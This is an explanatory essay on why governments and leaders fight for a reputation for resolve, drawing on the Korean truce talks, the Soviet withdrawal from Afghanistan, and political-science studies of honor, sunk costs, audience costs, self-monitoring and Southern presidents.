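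But Putin had begun massing troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, months before the scenes at Kabul airport (though the United States had agreed in 2020 to leave). He also had more direct information about what the Americans would do. Ukraine was not a treaty ally, and in December 2021 President Joe Biden said publicly that he was not considering sending American troops to fight for it. He never sent them. Putin seems to have misjudged how well the Ukrainians would fight and how much money and weaponry the West would send. The war in Afghanistan, where the United States had armed and paid for its partner for twenty years, gave him little reason to expect meager aid. Until Russian records open, nobody can rule out that Kabul made the difference in his decision, but the case for it rests mostly on the order of events and on taunts like Patrushev's.

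Allied leaders were divided over the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. Armin Laschet, then a candidate to succeed Angela Merkel as German chancellor, called it the biggest debacle in NATO's history. Good Authority quotes him and several other European critics, then argues that such fears were as mistaken in 2021 as in 1975. *Fact-checking Joe Biden on U.S. credibility as military withdraws from Afghanistan* (Valverde, 2021) found that the leaders then in office in Germany, Britain, Italy and France did not publicly question American credibility. According to an expert view published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), European allies were already more worried about the American shift toward Asia and Donald Trump's transactional approach to NATO, and Asian allies about the growth of Chinese and North Korean nuclear forces.

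Surveys of more than 17,000 people in 24 countries found clearly lower approval of American leadership after the fall of Kabul than just before it, although rival powers did not become more popular. But people can disapprove of a botched evacuation without doubting American promises. In an experiment about the defense of South Korea, researchers reminded some participants in two countries of the withdrawal and found no significant effect in either country. Confidence in American military support was, if anything, slightly higher among those who were reminded.

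The harm may have been greater among groups with no treaty to rely on. The Middle East Institute's *America's Reputation and Local Actors' Trust Vacuum* argues that the withdrawal from Afghanistan, together with other decisions since 2019, could make local militias and officials less willing to work with American forces. Those partners have the most reason to fear being left behind as the Afghans were.

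The Taliban had mostly stopped attacking Americans after the 2020 agreement, and they would almost certainly have started again if the United States had broken it by staying in Afghanistan. Biden would then have had to send more troops to a war that had already killed about 2,400 American soldiers. Staying probably would not have restrained Putin, who invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014 while tens of thousands of Americans were still fighting in Afghanistan.

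## What keeps a war going: reputation, sunk costs, honor or domestic politics?

A government that stays out of a war shows only that it did not think the place was worth fighting for. If it fights for years and then leaves, it also shows its enemies roughly how much it will lose before it gives up. They may then expect it to give up at a similar point elsewhere, as bin Laden did after the United States withdrew from Somalia.

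Governments also tend to want more from a war as it goes on. In 1950, American-led United Nations forces entered the Korean War to stop North Korea from conquering the South. When the fighting went well, they tried to unify the country, but a Chinese army drove them back. By the summer of 1951 the front was close to the prewar border at the 38th parallel, and a truce there would have met their original aim. But Boose (2000), in *The Korean War Truce Talks*, points out that China and North Korea could have presented the same truce as a victory, because it would have removed UN forces from the North.

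Staying longer does not always make leaving more damaging, though. McNaughton's "good doctor" reasoning about Vietnam implies that a government that has already fought hard has less reason to keep fighting for its reputation, so we have to consider what else might stop it from leaving.

### Other motives for fighting on

Sunk costs are past losses that no present choice can recover. They should not affect a decision to continue, but they often do. In a 1985 study, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer had a university theater give a discount to randomly chosen season-ticket buyers. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, even though everyone held the same ticket. One explanation is that each further loss hurts less than the last, so people who are already losing will gamble on a small chance of winning everything back. Another is that they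 don't want to admit their first decision was wrong.

People who fight for honor value standing firm for its own sake. Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, follows Barry O'Neill in separating personal honor, which means having certain good qualities, from social honor, which is the group's belief that someone has them. Unlike a leader who cares about personal honor, one who cares only about social honor could accept a humiliating peace if nobody found out about it.

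Audience costs are the domestic punishment a leader expects for backing down from a public threat or commitment. In a 2007 survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Tomz found that Americans thought worse of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in 2011 that real leaders usually keep their threats vague, and that voters care more about whether they like a policy than about whether the leader kept his word.

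Finally, a leader may gamble on victory to stay in office. George Downs and David Rocke called this "gambling for resurrection" in 1994. Suppose that if the country quits now, it loses 20 and the leader loses their job. Fighting on offers a 10 percent chance of gaining 50 and a 90 percent chance of losing 60. On average, the country would then lose 49, much more than by quitting. But only victory would save the leader's job, so fighting on gives them a 10 percent chance of keeping it. Voters help create this problem when they cannot tell a bad decision from bad luck and remove any leader who loses.

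In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argues that leaders are most tempted to keep fighting a losing war in regimes that are neither democratic nor thoroughly repressive. These leaders risk prison, exile or death after even a modest defeat, so a crushing defeat is not much worse for them personally. Goemans uses this to explain why Germany's leaders in the First World War raised their demands for a peace settlement as their prospects got worse.

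These motives predict different behavior when circumstances change:

| Motive | If only the enemy would know who gave way | If a leader who did not start the war takes over | If no later disputes are likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation for resolve | Quits sooner, unless the enemy is the main worry | Little change, if rivals judge the country and not the leader | Quits sooner |
| Sunk costs | No change | Quits sooner, unless the new leader feels bound to justify the losses | No change |
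| Honor | Quits sooner for social honor, no change for personal honor | Depends on whose honor is at stake | No change |
| Audience costs | Quits sooner | Quits sooner, if the new leader made no promises | No change |
| Gamble for office | Quits sooner | Quits sooner, if voters blame the old leader | No change |

Governments can rarely leave a war in secret, because troop withdrawals are visible. But they can hide some of the terms, as Kennedy did during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis when he privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A leader who will make a concession only in secret is worried about how others will see it, but the secrecy doesn't show whether he is worried about voters or foreign governments.

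The last column distinguishes reputation from the other motives. A government fighting only for its reputation has no reason to fight in its last dispute, just as the store in the chain-store game has no reason to fight in the last town. This is hard to test because governments almost never think they are in their last dispute. Nazi Germany was close to that position in the spring of 1945. Hitler had no later challengers to deter, yet he kept fighting until Soviet troops were a few streets from his bunker. He had sworn never to repeat the surrender of 1918 and could expect no mercy from the victors, so honor and a personal gamble both fit his behavior much better than reputation does.

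### Fifteen months over the Korean prisoners

The Korean truce talks began in July 1951. By the end of November, the two sides had agreed on a ceasefire line close to the one where the war ended twenty months later. By the following spring, they had settled almost everything except what to do with prisoners who did not want to go home.

Boose traces the American position to President Truman. After the Second World War the Allies had forced huge numbers of Soviet prisoners to return home, where many faced long imprisonment or death, and Truman did not want to repeat this. General Matthew Ridgway, the UN commander, objected that refusing to force prisoners home would delay a truce and endanger the prisoners in Communist hands. Other officials liked the propaganda value of enemy soldiers rejecting Communism. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* (1952) records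 that Truman approved the policy on 8 February 1952, and that his defense secretary, Robert Lovett, asked him not to regard it as "definitive."

Lovett evidently wanted room to change course later, but that soon became harder. In April the UN side announced that only 70,000 of its more than 170,000 prisoners wanted to go home. Boose thinks the Communists might have accepted some form of voluntary return if most of the prisoners had chosen to go home, but they said a figure this low could not even be a basis for discussion. They also had grounds to doubt the figure, because the screening had been violent at times. The Lieber Institute's *Prisoner of War Repatriation and Interpretive Choice* also mentions reports of elaborate psychological campaigns to turn prisoners against returning. By July the UN side had raised its figure to 83,000, of whom only 6,400 were Chinese.

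The Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, explained privately why he would not accept this offer. Mao (1952), in *Ciphered Telegram No. 21646 from Mao Zedong to Filippov*, sent Stalin (code-named Filippov) a copy of his 15 July message to Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader. Rejecting the offer, he wrote, would have "only one harmful consequence," further losses. Accepting it while American planes were bombing North Korea would make the enemy more ambitious and "undermine our prestige." He expected the Americans to treat acceptance as weakness and press harder, and then "the whole game will be lost." He also thought the Americans might offer more if the Communists held firm.

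This is Pericles's argument about Megara again, in a secret message to an ally whom Mao had little reason to impress with talk of toughness. (He did need to persuade Kim to accept more bombing, so the message isn't wholly free of salesmanship.)

Four days later the American side, with General Mark Clark now in Ridgway's place, was reasoning the same way. Clark (1952), in *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Clark) to the Joint Chiefs*, passed on his chief negotiator's opinion that the Communists might be bluffing because they thought they saw "weakness or indecision," and that firmness was essential. Each side refused to concede because it believed the other would respond to a concession by demanding more, so neither could learn whether that was true.

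Kim's priorities were different. American bombers were wrecking his country, and in a message to Stalin that same week he urged a move toward "the soonest conclusion of an armistice," although he still wanted all the prisoners back. But he depended on Chinese troops and told Mao that he agreed with him. In *Ciphered telegram, Filippov (Stalin) to Mao Zedong* (1952), Stalin called Mao's position "completely correct."

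Another reason Mao and Stalin continued the war was that they thought it distracted the United States from preparing for a new world war. The Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between I.V. Stalin and Zhou Enlai* (1952) record what Mao's premier, Zhou Enlai, told Stalin in Moscow in August about the disagreement with the North Koreans. The North Koreans thought they were now losing more men every day than the number of prisoners in dispute, but Mao thought the distraction helped China. Stalin agreed with Mao and said that the North Koreans had "lost nothing, except for casualties."

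The North Koreans exaggerated their complaint, but the figures supported their point. Zhou counted about 116,000 prisoners and the Americans were offering 83,000, a difference of about 33,000. Boose puts Chinese and North Korean casualties in the last fifteen months of the war at some 250,000, or nearly 17,000 a month, so the Communists had as many casualties every two months as the number of prisoners they were trying to get back. The UN side had more than 125,000 casualties in the same period, and in the end about 50,000 prisoners refused to go home.

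The same minutes show Zhou looking for a way to settle. He told Stalin that China should accept even a small American compromise, and suggested that a neutral country such as India could hold the disputed prisoners until the two sides agreed on what to do with them. Stalin did not rule this out. Meanwhile, in a meeting whose record the Office of the Historian has published, American officials discussed a proposal that one of them called a "face-saving device for the Communists" and said would not weaken the principle of no forced return. According to the Office of the Historian's *July 16–October 8, 1952*, Washington also considered returning the willing prisoners first and leaving the rest to a conference after the armistice. The Defense Department and Clark opposed that idea, and in October the UN side walked out of the talks.

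Both governments then tried to break the deadlock by force, and neither succeeded. The Communists changed their position only in March 1953, after Stalin's death. His successors wanted calmer relations with the West, and China was eager to rebuild its economy. The Americans had also made a small first move in February by proposing an exchange of sick and wounded prisoners. On 30 March Zhou publicly proposed that prisoners who refused to go home be sent to a neutral state, much as he had suggested to Stalin seven months earlier.

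The two sides did not agree on the details until June. By then American planes were bombing irrigation dams near Pyongyang, and American officials were hinting at using nuclear weapons. Mao had argued the previous summer that giving way under bombing would lose the whole game, but this concern for reputation did not ultimately stop him from accepting terms under heavier bombing. Boose thinks it is unclear how much these threats mattered compared with Soviet pressure and the last American concessions.

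Admiral C. Turner Joy, the chief UN negotiator until May 1952, later said that voluntary return "cost us over a year of war." The legal scholar Howard Levie, quoted by the Lieber Institute, thought the two sides would probably have signed an armistice in June or July 1952 without the dispute.

### The Soviet exit from Afghanistan

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to prop up its Communist government against a spreading revolt. Within three years the Soviet leadership was exploring a way out through UN-sponsored talks. The last troops left in February 1989.

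Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and soon wanted to end the war in Afghanistan. That October he told the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, that the Afghan government would have to learn to defend itself by the following summer. At a Politburo meeting in November 1986, he set a deadline of one year, or two at most. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, told the meeting that Soviet soldiers had occupied nearly all of the country at one time or another, but the rebels still held most of it. The war killed far more Afghans than Soviet soldiers. By official Soviet figures, about 14,000 Soviet soldiers died, about 2,000 of them from the start of 1987 onward.

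In February 1987, Gorbachev explained to the Politburo why Soviet troops had not yet left Afghanistan. He said they could leave quickly and blame everything on their predecessors, but India and African governments worried that this would damage Soviet authority among the movements and countries that relied on Moscow. He also said that a million Soviet soldiers had served in Afghanistan, and that people at home would ask why soldiers had died there.

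In *A Long Goodbye* (2011), the historian Artemy Kalinovsky argues that Soviet leaders stayed in Afghanistan as long as they did largely because they feared that failure there would ruin their reputation as a defender of Third World allies. They kept trying to build an Afghan government that could survive without them. The reputation they were protecting was closer to one for loyalty than one for toughness. Gorbachev was more afraid that allies would stop trusting Soviet promises than that the United States would attack somewhere else.

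But the Soviet Union had other reasons for wanting that government to survive. Afghanistan was on its border, and Gorbachev did not want a hostile state there or a massacre of the people who had worked with Soviet forces. He also hoped the United States would stop arming the rebels as part of a settlement. These issue stakes would have mattered even if no ally had been watching.

Gorbachev's slow withdrawal from Afghanistan is hard to explain as a gamble to stay in office. He had not ordered the invasion, he had publicly called the war a bleeding wound, and he could have gained at home by blaming the dead men who started it. By choosing a slower exit, he became more responsible for the war.

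### Do new leaders quit sooner?

Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, found that domestic audiences punished leaders who lost a war only if those leaders were "culpable" for it. Leaders were culpable if they were in charge when the war began, or if they took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Culpable leaders also got better results from their wars. Croco's later book, *Peace at What Price?*, argues that leaders who expect this punishment fight very differently from those who do not, according to its publisher's summary.

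Culpable leaders may get better results because they have more to lose and so fight harder. But the difference could also arise because leaders choose which wars to start and presumably avoid those they expect to lose, while a successor may inherit a war that is already going badly. Croco's findings are good evidence that new leaders have less to fear from a defeat, but not that they quit sooner.

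Individual cases vary a lot in how quickly a new leader ends an inherited war. Eisenhower and Nixon both inherited an Asian war from the other party, so neither was culpable by Croco's definition. Eisenhower had a truce in six months, while Nixon took four years and had the 1972 election to consider. Gorbachev, whose own party had started the war he inherited, took nearly four. Renshon notes that replacing the person in charge often fails to stop an escalation, because successors go to great lengths to justify what their predecessors did, and gives Nixon as an example.

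The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric has better evidence that leaders' fear for their own future can prolong a war. In October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, for crimes committed under his rule. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes, and it showed other leaders that exile might no longer be safe. Krcmaric defines culpability differently from Croco, as responsibility for human rights abuses. After 1998, culpable leaders were less likely to go into exile and their civil wars lasted longer, whereas culpability had made no difference to either before then.

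An arrest in London changed what would happen to the leader personally, but not what rebels in other countries would infer from a government's surrender. Other things also changed around 1998, so the comparison is imperfect, but it isolates the personal motive much better than any single war can.

### Fear of losing face in the laboratory

Renshon tested whether fear of losing status makes people keep putting money into a failing investment. His participants included 77 people from a Harvard program for senior officials, mostly high-ranking American civil servants and military officers, and 64 other adults from the Boston area of similar age and education. He randomly assigned them to write about how they might lose status among their colleagues, how they might gain it, or a typical day at work.

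Everyone then played the "Island Game." Each player began with half of an island and 100 soldiers worth 10 cents each. On every turn, players could stop and keep their remaining money or spend up to 15 soldiers to try to take more territory. Capturing the whole island would win them $200. Renshon had rigged the game so that players lost ground every turn. Nobody won the prize, and the more soldiers they spent, the less money they took home.

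Writing an essay about losing status made people feel lower in status than those who wrote about a typical day, by roughly half a standard deviation as estimated from the test statistics. They also spent more on the island, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Renshon did find a significant difference in how powerful and less powerful people reacted. After writing about losing status, the less powerful spent more than the powerful. Among those who had not written about losing status, power made no detectable difference. The pattern held whether he measured power by how many people someone had managed or by how powerful they felt, but was weaker when he compared the officials with the other adults.

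The average effect could be due to chance, so Renshon's article goes too far in calling this "strong evidence" that fear of losing status harms decisions. The finding about power is firmer, but each essay group had fewer than fifty people, and Renshon did not assign power at random, so powerful people may differ from others in ways he did not measure.

The experiment still helps separate motives. The players had no later opponents to deter, and the essay had nothing to do with the island. If the threat made some of them spend more, it did so by changing their state of mind rather than through a calculation about future challengers. They did have a small audience, since Renshon says players kept checking with each other to see who had won. He also tried to vary how strongly players felt their past losses. This made no difference on average, but he suspects other parts of the instructions masked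 the effect, so the result is weak evidence about sunk costs.

### What voters reward

Audience costs depend on a leader having promised something. In *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, Friedman shows that leaders can gain from looking tough even if they have promised nothing, and even if voters would prefer a different policy.

In an online survey of 1,000 Americans in 2021, Friedman described imaginary presidential candidates, each with five foreign policy positions drawn at random from a list of 52. Respondents rated each candidate's strength as a leader on a four-point scale. Candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher than candidates with five dovish ones, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. But respondents did not agree more with the hawkish candidates than with the dovish ones.

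Hawkish positions made candidates look stronger on all 26 issues in the survey. For example, candidates who wanted to keep American troops in Afghanistan scored 0.20 points higher for strength than those who wanted to withdraw them. Respondents agreed slightly less with the candidates who wanted to stay, although that difference could be due to chance.

Friedman also studied 8,480 respondents to American election surveys between 1980 and 2008. In nearly every election year, the typical voter wanted military spending to stay the same. Voters still saw the candidate who would spend more as the stronger leader, and they were more likely to vote for that candidate, even after Friedman accounted for party, ideology and their own views on spending. He estimates that seeming stronger explains about half of this advantage, though the estimate is very imprecise. Party loyalty affected how strong a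 candidate seemed far more than military spending did.

Politicians have long understood this. In 1960 only 22 percent of Americans thought the country was spending too little on defense, but John F. Kennedy made a military buildup central to his campaign. One adviser wrote that Kennedy's main purpose on foreign affairs should be "to enhance his image." Friedman also quotes Dick Morris, who managed Bill Clinton's 1996 campaign, telling Clinton that he wanted to bomb Serbia "to look strong."

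A president could therefore keep troops in a war that voters dislike because leaving would make him look weak to those same voters. Observers would find it hard to distinguish this motive from concern for the country's reputation abroad, which is probably the reason the president would give. But Friedman's respondents judged candidates, not presidents who were losing a war. A long, losing war might make a leader look incompetent as well as strong, and Friedman's survey did not test which impression would matter more to voters.

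### Which wars reputation explains

The strongest evidence for a reputational motive comes from private records in which leaders say what later trouble they fear. Mao's telegram of July 1952 and the American memos of 1965 on Vietnam are both records of this kind. Mao's refusal of that particular offer can therefore count as a decision to fight for reputation.

Stalin and Mao's wish to keep the Americans tied down in Korea explains the rest of the Korean delay better than a fear of looking weak. On 3 December 1952 the UN General Assembly endorsed an Indian plan to put prisoners who refused to return in the hands of a neutral commission. Accepting an Indian plan would have looked much less like giving in to American bombing, yet the Communists didn't take up the idea until almost four months later, after Stalin died.

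Truman would have had the same reason to protect the prisoners if no other government had been watching. The fear of looking weak probably made American officials slower to compromise, but the dispute began with the principle of protecting the prisoners.

Reputation deserves more weight as an explanation for the Soviet delay in leaving Afghanistan, because Gorbachev wanted to leave, could have blamed others, and told his colleagues that an abrupt exit would alarm the Soviet Union's friends. But the wish for a friendly neighbor would also have slowed the withdrawal. His remark about the million soldiers could reflect sunk costs, honor or a fear of blame at home, and he may not have distinguished between them himself.

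## Which leaders fight for reputation?

Barack Obama used to tell his staff that bombing someone to prove you are willing to do it was "just about the worst reason to use force." But two earlier Democratic presidents did worry about looking weak. Bill Clinton warned in 1993 that American credibility would suffer badly if the troops in Somalia were to "cut and run," and Lyndon Johnson feared looking like a paper tiger in Vietnam. Yarhi-Milo (2018), in *Who Fights for Reputation*, also describes a split in Britain in the mid-1930s, when Neville Chamberlain rarely mentioned the country's reputation for resolve in discussing Germany and Japan, while Winston Churchill and several cabinet ministers often did.

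Most earlier researchers explained why leaders fight for reputation by their situation, such as how likely another challenge was. But Chamberlain and Churchill responded differently to the same Germany. Yarhi-Milo therefore explains the difference by personality. She takes no position on whether the leaders who worried about reputation were right to do so.

### Self-monitoring

Self-monitoring is the tendency to manage one's behavior for the impression it makes on others. The psychologist Mark Snyder introduced the idea in 1974, with a questionnaire of true-or-false statements such as "I would probably make a good actor." High self-monitors notice how people react to them and adjust, while low self-monitors behave much the same in front of everyone, partly because they value being true to themselves and partly because they are worse at performing. The trait is partly inherited and changes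 little after childhood, so presidents' levels of self-monitoring are largely set before they take office.

Yarhi-Milo argues that high self-monitors want status, which they gain in a military crisis by looking resolute. In her account, they want it mostly because it is satisfying in itself, and less for any deterrent effect. Her theory is therefore closer to what Renshon calls social honor than to Schelling's calculation about later disputes. In *Fighting for face*, Haslam (2019) notes the irony that the leaders who most want to look steadfast are the most changeable.

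A leader who wants to look resolute must still decide whether to use force to do it. Yarhi-Milo calls leaders who think force usually works hawks and those who doubt it doves, which gives four types:

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-monitor** | Readily fights for reputation (Reagan) | Tries other means first, but will fight for reputation (Clinton) |
| **Low self-monitor** | Fights for material interests, seldom for reputation (no president) | Reluctant to fight, least of all for reputation (Carter) |

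She expects self-monitoring to matter more among doves than among hawks. Hawks often have other reasons to use force, while reputation may be the only reason strong enough for a dove. A high self-monitoring dove may therefore fight over something that a low self-monitoring hawk would ignore.

### Tests on the public and on presidents

Yarhi-Milo and the political scientist Joshua Kertzer first tested this on about 2,000 Americans and a national sample of Israeli Jews, who took the personality questionnaire and read about an imaginary military crisis. When reminded that the international community was watching, doves with high self-monitoring were significantly more willing to fight for reputation than other doves. Among hawks, self-monitoring made no real difference.

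That is roughly what the theory predicts, but only if the hawks thought the stakes were high. Michael Poznansky, a reviewer in the roundtable by Colgan and colleagues, points out that when little is at stake, hawks who are low self-monitors should also hold back. Unless we know how serious the imaginary crisis seemed to them, we can't tell whether their answers support the theory.

Yarhi-Milo could not give presidents a personality test, so she had 68 presidential historians fill in the questionnaire for the presidents they knew best, from Harry Truman to George W. Bush. She asked them to describe each man as he was before his first election, and avoided hinting that the study was about foreign policy. Kennedy, Johnson, Reagan and Clinton came out as high self-monitors, and Ford, Carter and George H. W. Bush as low. She could not classify the other four. But the historians knew what each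 president went on to do, and may have found that hard to set aside.

She then compared these ratings with a standard list of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. High self-monitors took part in and started about twice as many disputes as low self-monitors, even after she accounted for conditions at home and abroad. According to the abstract of the book's statistical chapter, *Self-Monitoring, US Presidents, and International Crises*, high self-monitors were also more likely to prevail.

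These effects are large but are based on very few people. Four presidents clearly belong to one group and three to the other, and the borderline cases are open to interpretation. Haslam describes Truman and Nixon as low self-monitors who started the fewest disputes, whereas Rachel Whitlark, another reviewer in the roundtable, lists both among those who cannot be classified.

No president met Yarhi-Milo's criteria for a hawkish low self-monitor. Carla Martínez Machain objects that Yarhi-Milo can therefore compare high and low self-monitors only among doves. Gerald Ford came close to qualifying. By Haslam's account, the historians rated him low on self-monitoring and his speeches were hawkish. A better example is Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, who believed in military strength but argued for restraint in Lebanon and Grenada because he saw no vital interest in either place.

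Most presidents scored fairly high on self-monitoring. Yarhi-Milo suggests that voters like high self-monitors because they are personable. If so, elections may favor people who are unusually willing to fight for reputation. Whitlark replies that testing this would take a different kind of study.

### Carter, Reagan and Clinton

Yarhi-Milo also studied how three presidents made decisions in crises. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, urged him to confront the Soviet Union so that the United States would not look weak. Carter usually sided with his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, who disagreed. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter adopted a tougher policy, but Yarhi-Milo finds that he never accepted Brzezinski's reason for it.

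Whitlark thinks Carter's priorities explain this just as well, without reference to his personality. Carter stayed out of the conflict in the Horn of Africa while he was trying to complete an arms control treaty with Moscow, and he became tougher over Afghanistan once he saw a threat to American interests.

The disagreements among advisers are harder to explain that way, because they faced the same crisis with much the same information. Yarhi-Milo judged Brzezinski a high self-monitor and Vance a low one, and they disagreed as her theory predicts. Weinberger and George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, also disagreed over Lebanon as the theory predicts. Whitlark considers the advisers the best evidence in the book. Poznansky complains that Yarhi-Milo never explains why she chose these advisers over others who took part. She answers that she picked the two most influential in each administration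 and lacked enough material to assess the personalities of the rest.

A president who wants to fight for reputation cannot always do so. Reagan wanted to keep the Marines in Lebanon but gave up when it became clear that Congress would not let him. Clinton said that American troops would leave Somalia only "on our own terms," but he announced their withdrawal in the same speech.

Kenneth Schultz makes the broader objection that nobody has shown which of Johnson's characteristics mattered most in his decision to escalate in Vietnam. Other scholars have linked the use of force to leaders' upbringing, military service and beliefs about where threats come from. Together, their work implies that Johnson escalated because he was a Southerner, because he thought most threats came from external aggression, because he had served in the military but seen little combat, or because he was a high self-monitor.

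Yarhi-Milo replies that none of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, had the same effect when she substituted them for self-monitoring. She also says that a Southern upbringing can't account for her results. She agrees that scholars now need to study how such traits combine. That will be difficult with only eleven presidents, because almost any two of them differ in many ways. Johnson's case also shows the limits of explaining a war by one man's character, since nearly all his advisers shared his fear for American credibility, and they are very unlikely to have all had his personality.

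### A Southern upbringing

*Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey 2016) compares presidents by where they grew up, which avoids having to rate their personalities. About a third of American presidents grew up in the South, where, according to historians and psychologists, white men have long felt a stronger duty to answer insults with force. If this makes Southern presidents care more about their reputation for resolve, they should behave differently from other presidents in disputes.

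The comparison resembles a natural experiment, in which circumstances divide people into groups for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. Foreign policy seldom decides American elections, and voters can't foresee most of the crises a president will face. Three of the Southerners took office only because their predecessors died. Comparing presidents of one country also removes the differences in geography and government that complicate comparisons between countries.

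An earlier version of the study, in Dafoe's 2012 thesis, covers 192 disputes between the United States and one other country from 1816 to 2001. Eleven Southern presidents handled 64 of them, and 23 other presidents handled the rest. In both versions, disputes under Southern presidents were about twice as likely to involve American force, lasted about twice as long, and were about three times as likely to end in an American victory.

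Southern presidents might have happened to govern in more dangerous times. To check this, Dafoe and Caughey matched each one with a non-Southerner who took office in similar conditions, based on the period, American power and the country's recent wars. In some versions of the analysis, they also matched on party, time in office, the economy and military service. They matched Johnson with Kennedy. Good matches were scarce, so in some versions they had to use Martin Van Buren as the match for James Madison, James Monroe and James Polk.

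To see whether chance could explain the results, they shuffled the label "Southern" among the presidents many times and recorded how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. Without matching, this happened 3 percent of the time. They then ran 96 versions of the test, varying the matches, the disputes and the definition of a Southerner. In the median version, chance produced such a difference 6.7 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that the two groups differ, but with so few presidents, the true difference could be much smaller than a doubling or tripling.

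The thesis considers several other explanations. Southern presidents might have been quicker to fight people they regarded as racially inferior, but non-white countries made up a slightly larger share of non-Southern presidents' opponents. Most Southern presidents were Democrats, but the pattern remained after matching on party. Southerners might also admire the military more. Dafoe and Caughey answer that this should have drawn them into more disputes, whereas both groups averaged about 1.6 a year. This answer is weaker than it seems, because rivals may avoid a president who likes fighting, just as they avoid one known to care about his reputation, so the number of disputes could stay the same in either case.

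Nor can the study tell whether Southern presidents were protecting a reputation or their honor.

The Southern theory and the self-monitoring theory also make different predictions about particular presidents. Carter, a Georgian, is one of Dafoe and Caughey's eleven Southerners, but he is Yarhi-Milo's main example of a president who would not fight for reputation. Dafoe and Caughey use Kennedy and Johnson to illustrate the effect of a Southern upbringing, and the thesis cites Logevall's view that Kennedy would not have escalated in Vietnam as Johnson did. Yet Yarhi-Milo's historians rated both men as high self-monitors. If Logevall is right about Kennedy, self-monitoring alone does not explain why Johnson escalated.

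### New leaders and repeat challengers

A leader may also have more reason to care about reputation at some times than at others. The political scientist Todd Sechser found that states resist threats more when the challenger is likely to threaten them again. The chain-store game predicts this, although a state might also resist because a concession would leave the challenger stronger for the next dispute.

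Leaders, unlike governments, know their time in office will end. Dafoe argues that leaders should care most about their reputation early in their tenure, because they have longer to benefit from it and other governments have not yet made up their minds about them.

He tested this on leaders from many countries by comparing each leader's early disputes with the same leader's later ones. Lasting differences between leaders or countries therefore can't explain the results. He estimates that ten more years in office make these differences:

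| | Typical level | Change after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of using force in a dispute | 45% | 4.5 points lower |
| Length of a dispute | 150 days | 18 days shorter |
| Deaths in a serious dispute | 500–1,000 | about 70 fewer |
| Chance of winning | 10% | 1 point lower |
| Chance of breaking an alliance commitment | 1% | 2.5 points higher |

The result for the use of force is the most reliable. The result for alliances rests on only 48 leaders, and the result for victory is weak enough to be due to chance. The weakness of the victory result matters because Dafoe relies mainly on it to answer another possible explanation, that leaders use less force later on simply because experience has made them better at handling disputes. He argues that experienced leaders would then win more often, and that they don't. His data show no sign that they do, but are too imprecise to rule it out.

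Two other patterns fit his theory. The decline in the use of force was steeper among leaders who took office after age 50, who have less time left to benefit from a reputation. It was also steeper outside full democracies, where a reputation probably belongs more to the ruler than to the country. But most of these changes amount to about a tenth over a decade, far less than the differences between Southern presidents and the others.

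How a new leader came to power may matter too. In research described by Binghamton University, disputes between rival countries from 1918 to 2007 were more likely to escalate under new democratic leaders who had replaced another party, and under autocrats with close ties to the previous regime. The researchers argue that new leaders act more aggressively than experienced leaders with the same resolve because seeming irresolute may force them to make large concessions. If Croco is right about culpability, leaders from a different party may be freer to end an old war but more anxious to prove themselves in a new dispute.

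### Reputations other than resolve

Whitlark suggests that leaders who care about their image may prefer to seem clever or prestigious rather than tough, and gives Donald Trump's nuclear talks with North Korea's Kim Jong Un as an example. Yarhi-Milo accepts that a leader might want to be known for protecting the environment or human rights, but argues that resolve is what brings status in a military crisis.

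Which leaders fight for reputation depends on their audience. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, Brutger and Kertzer (2018) used survey experiments and analyzed people's written answers to study which reputations the public cares about. Hawks and doves were equally concerned about reputation, but hawks worried that their country would look inconsistent, while doves worried that it would look belligerent and too ready to intervene in other countries' affairs.

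If a president threatens to bomb a country and then doesn't, hawks may think he has damaged the nation's reputation, while doves may think he would have damaged it more by going ahead. A high self-monitor whose supporters are mostly doves could have good reason to protect his image by backing down.

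## Is fighting for status the same as fighting for reputation?

A leader may want to look resolute so that others fear his country or so that they look up to it, and what he says often fits both motives. On 24 July 1914, a day after Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, warned his fellow ministers that if Russia abandoned Serbia, it would look like a "decadent State" and have to "take second place among the Powers." Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, describe two readings of this speech. Renshon thinks Russian leaders cared mostly about status. Jack Levy thinks they feared for their reputation for resolve and for the balance of power. He points out that Sazonov said little about status in his report to the tsar the next day, and gave Russia's sole aim as keeping Austria from dominating the Balkans.

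### How the two motives differ

A reputation for resolve is a prediction about what an actor will do, and many actors can benefit from having one at the same time. If two neighbors each believe that the other will defend its border, both are safer. The prediction can also deter a potential challenger even if only that challenger believes it.

Status requires the whole group to agree. Barry O'Neill, one of Renshon's reviewers, notes that it makes no sense to claim a high status that nobody else has noticed. Status is also relative. In a ranking of ten states, one that climbs from fifth to third pushes two others down a place. Dafoe and colleagues allow a partial exception for membership in a large group, where one more member barely lowers the standing of the rest.

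The motives overlap, because a state often needs a reputation for resolve to rank highly, and others may defer to a high-ranking state without a fight. But they predict different behavior:

| | Reputation for resolve | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whoever issues the challenge, even a strong opponent | A state that ranks higher than its strength deserves, or a weak bystander |
| Timing | When a challenge comes and more are likely to follow | When recognition falls short of what the state expects, perhaps years after a humiliation |
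| Stopping point | When more fighting would deter nobody else | When others concede the rank, even if no later challenge is likely |

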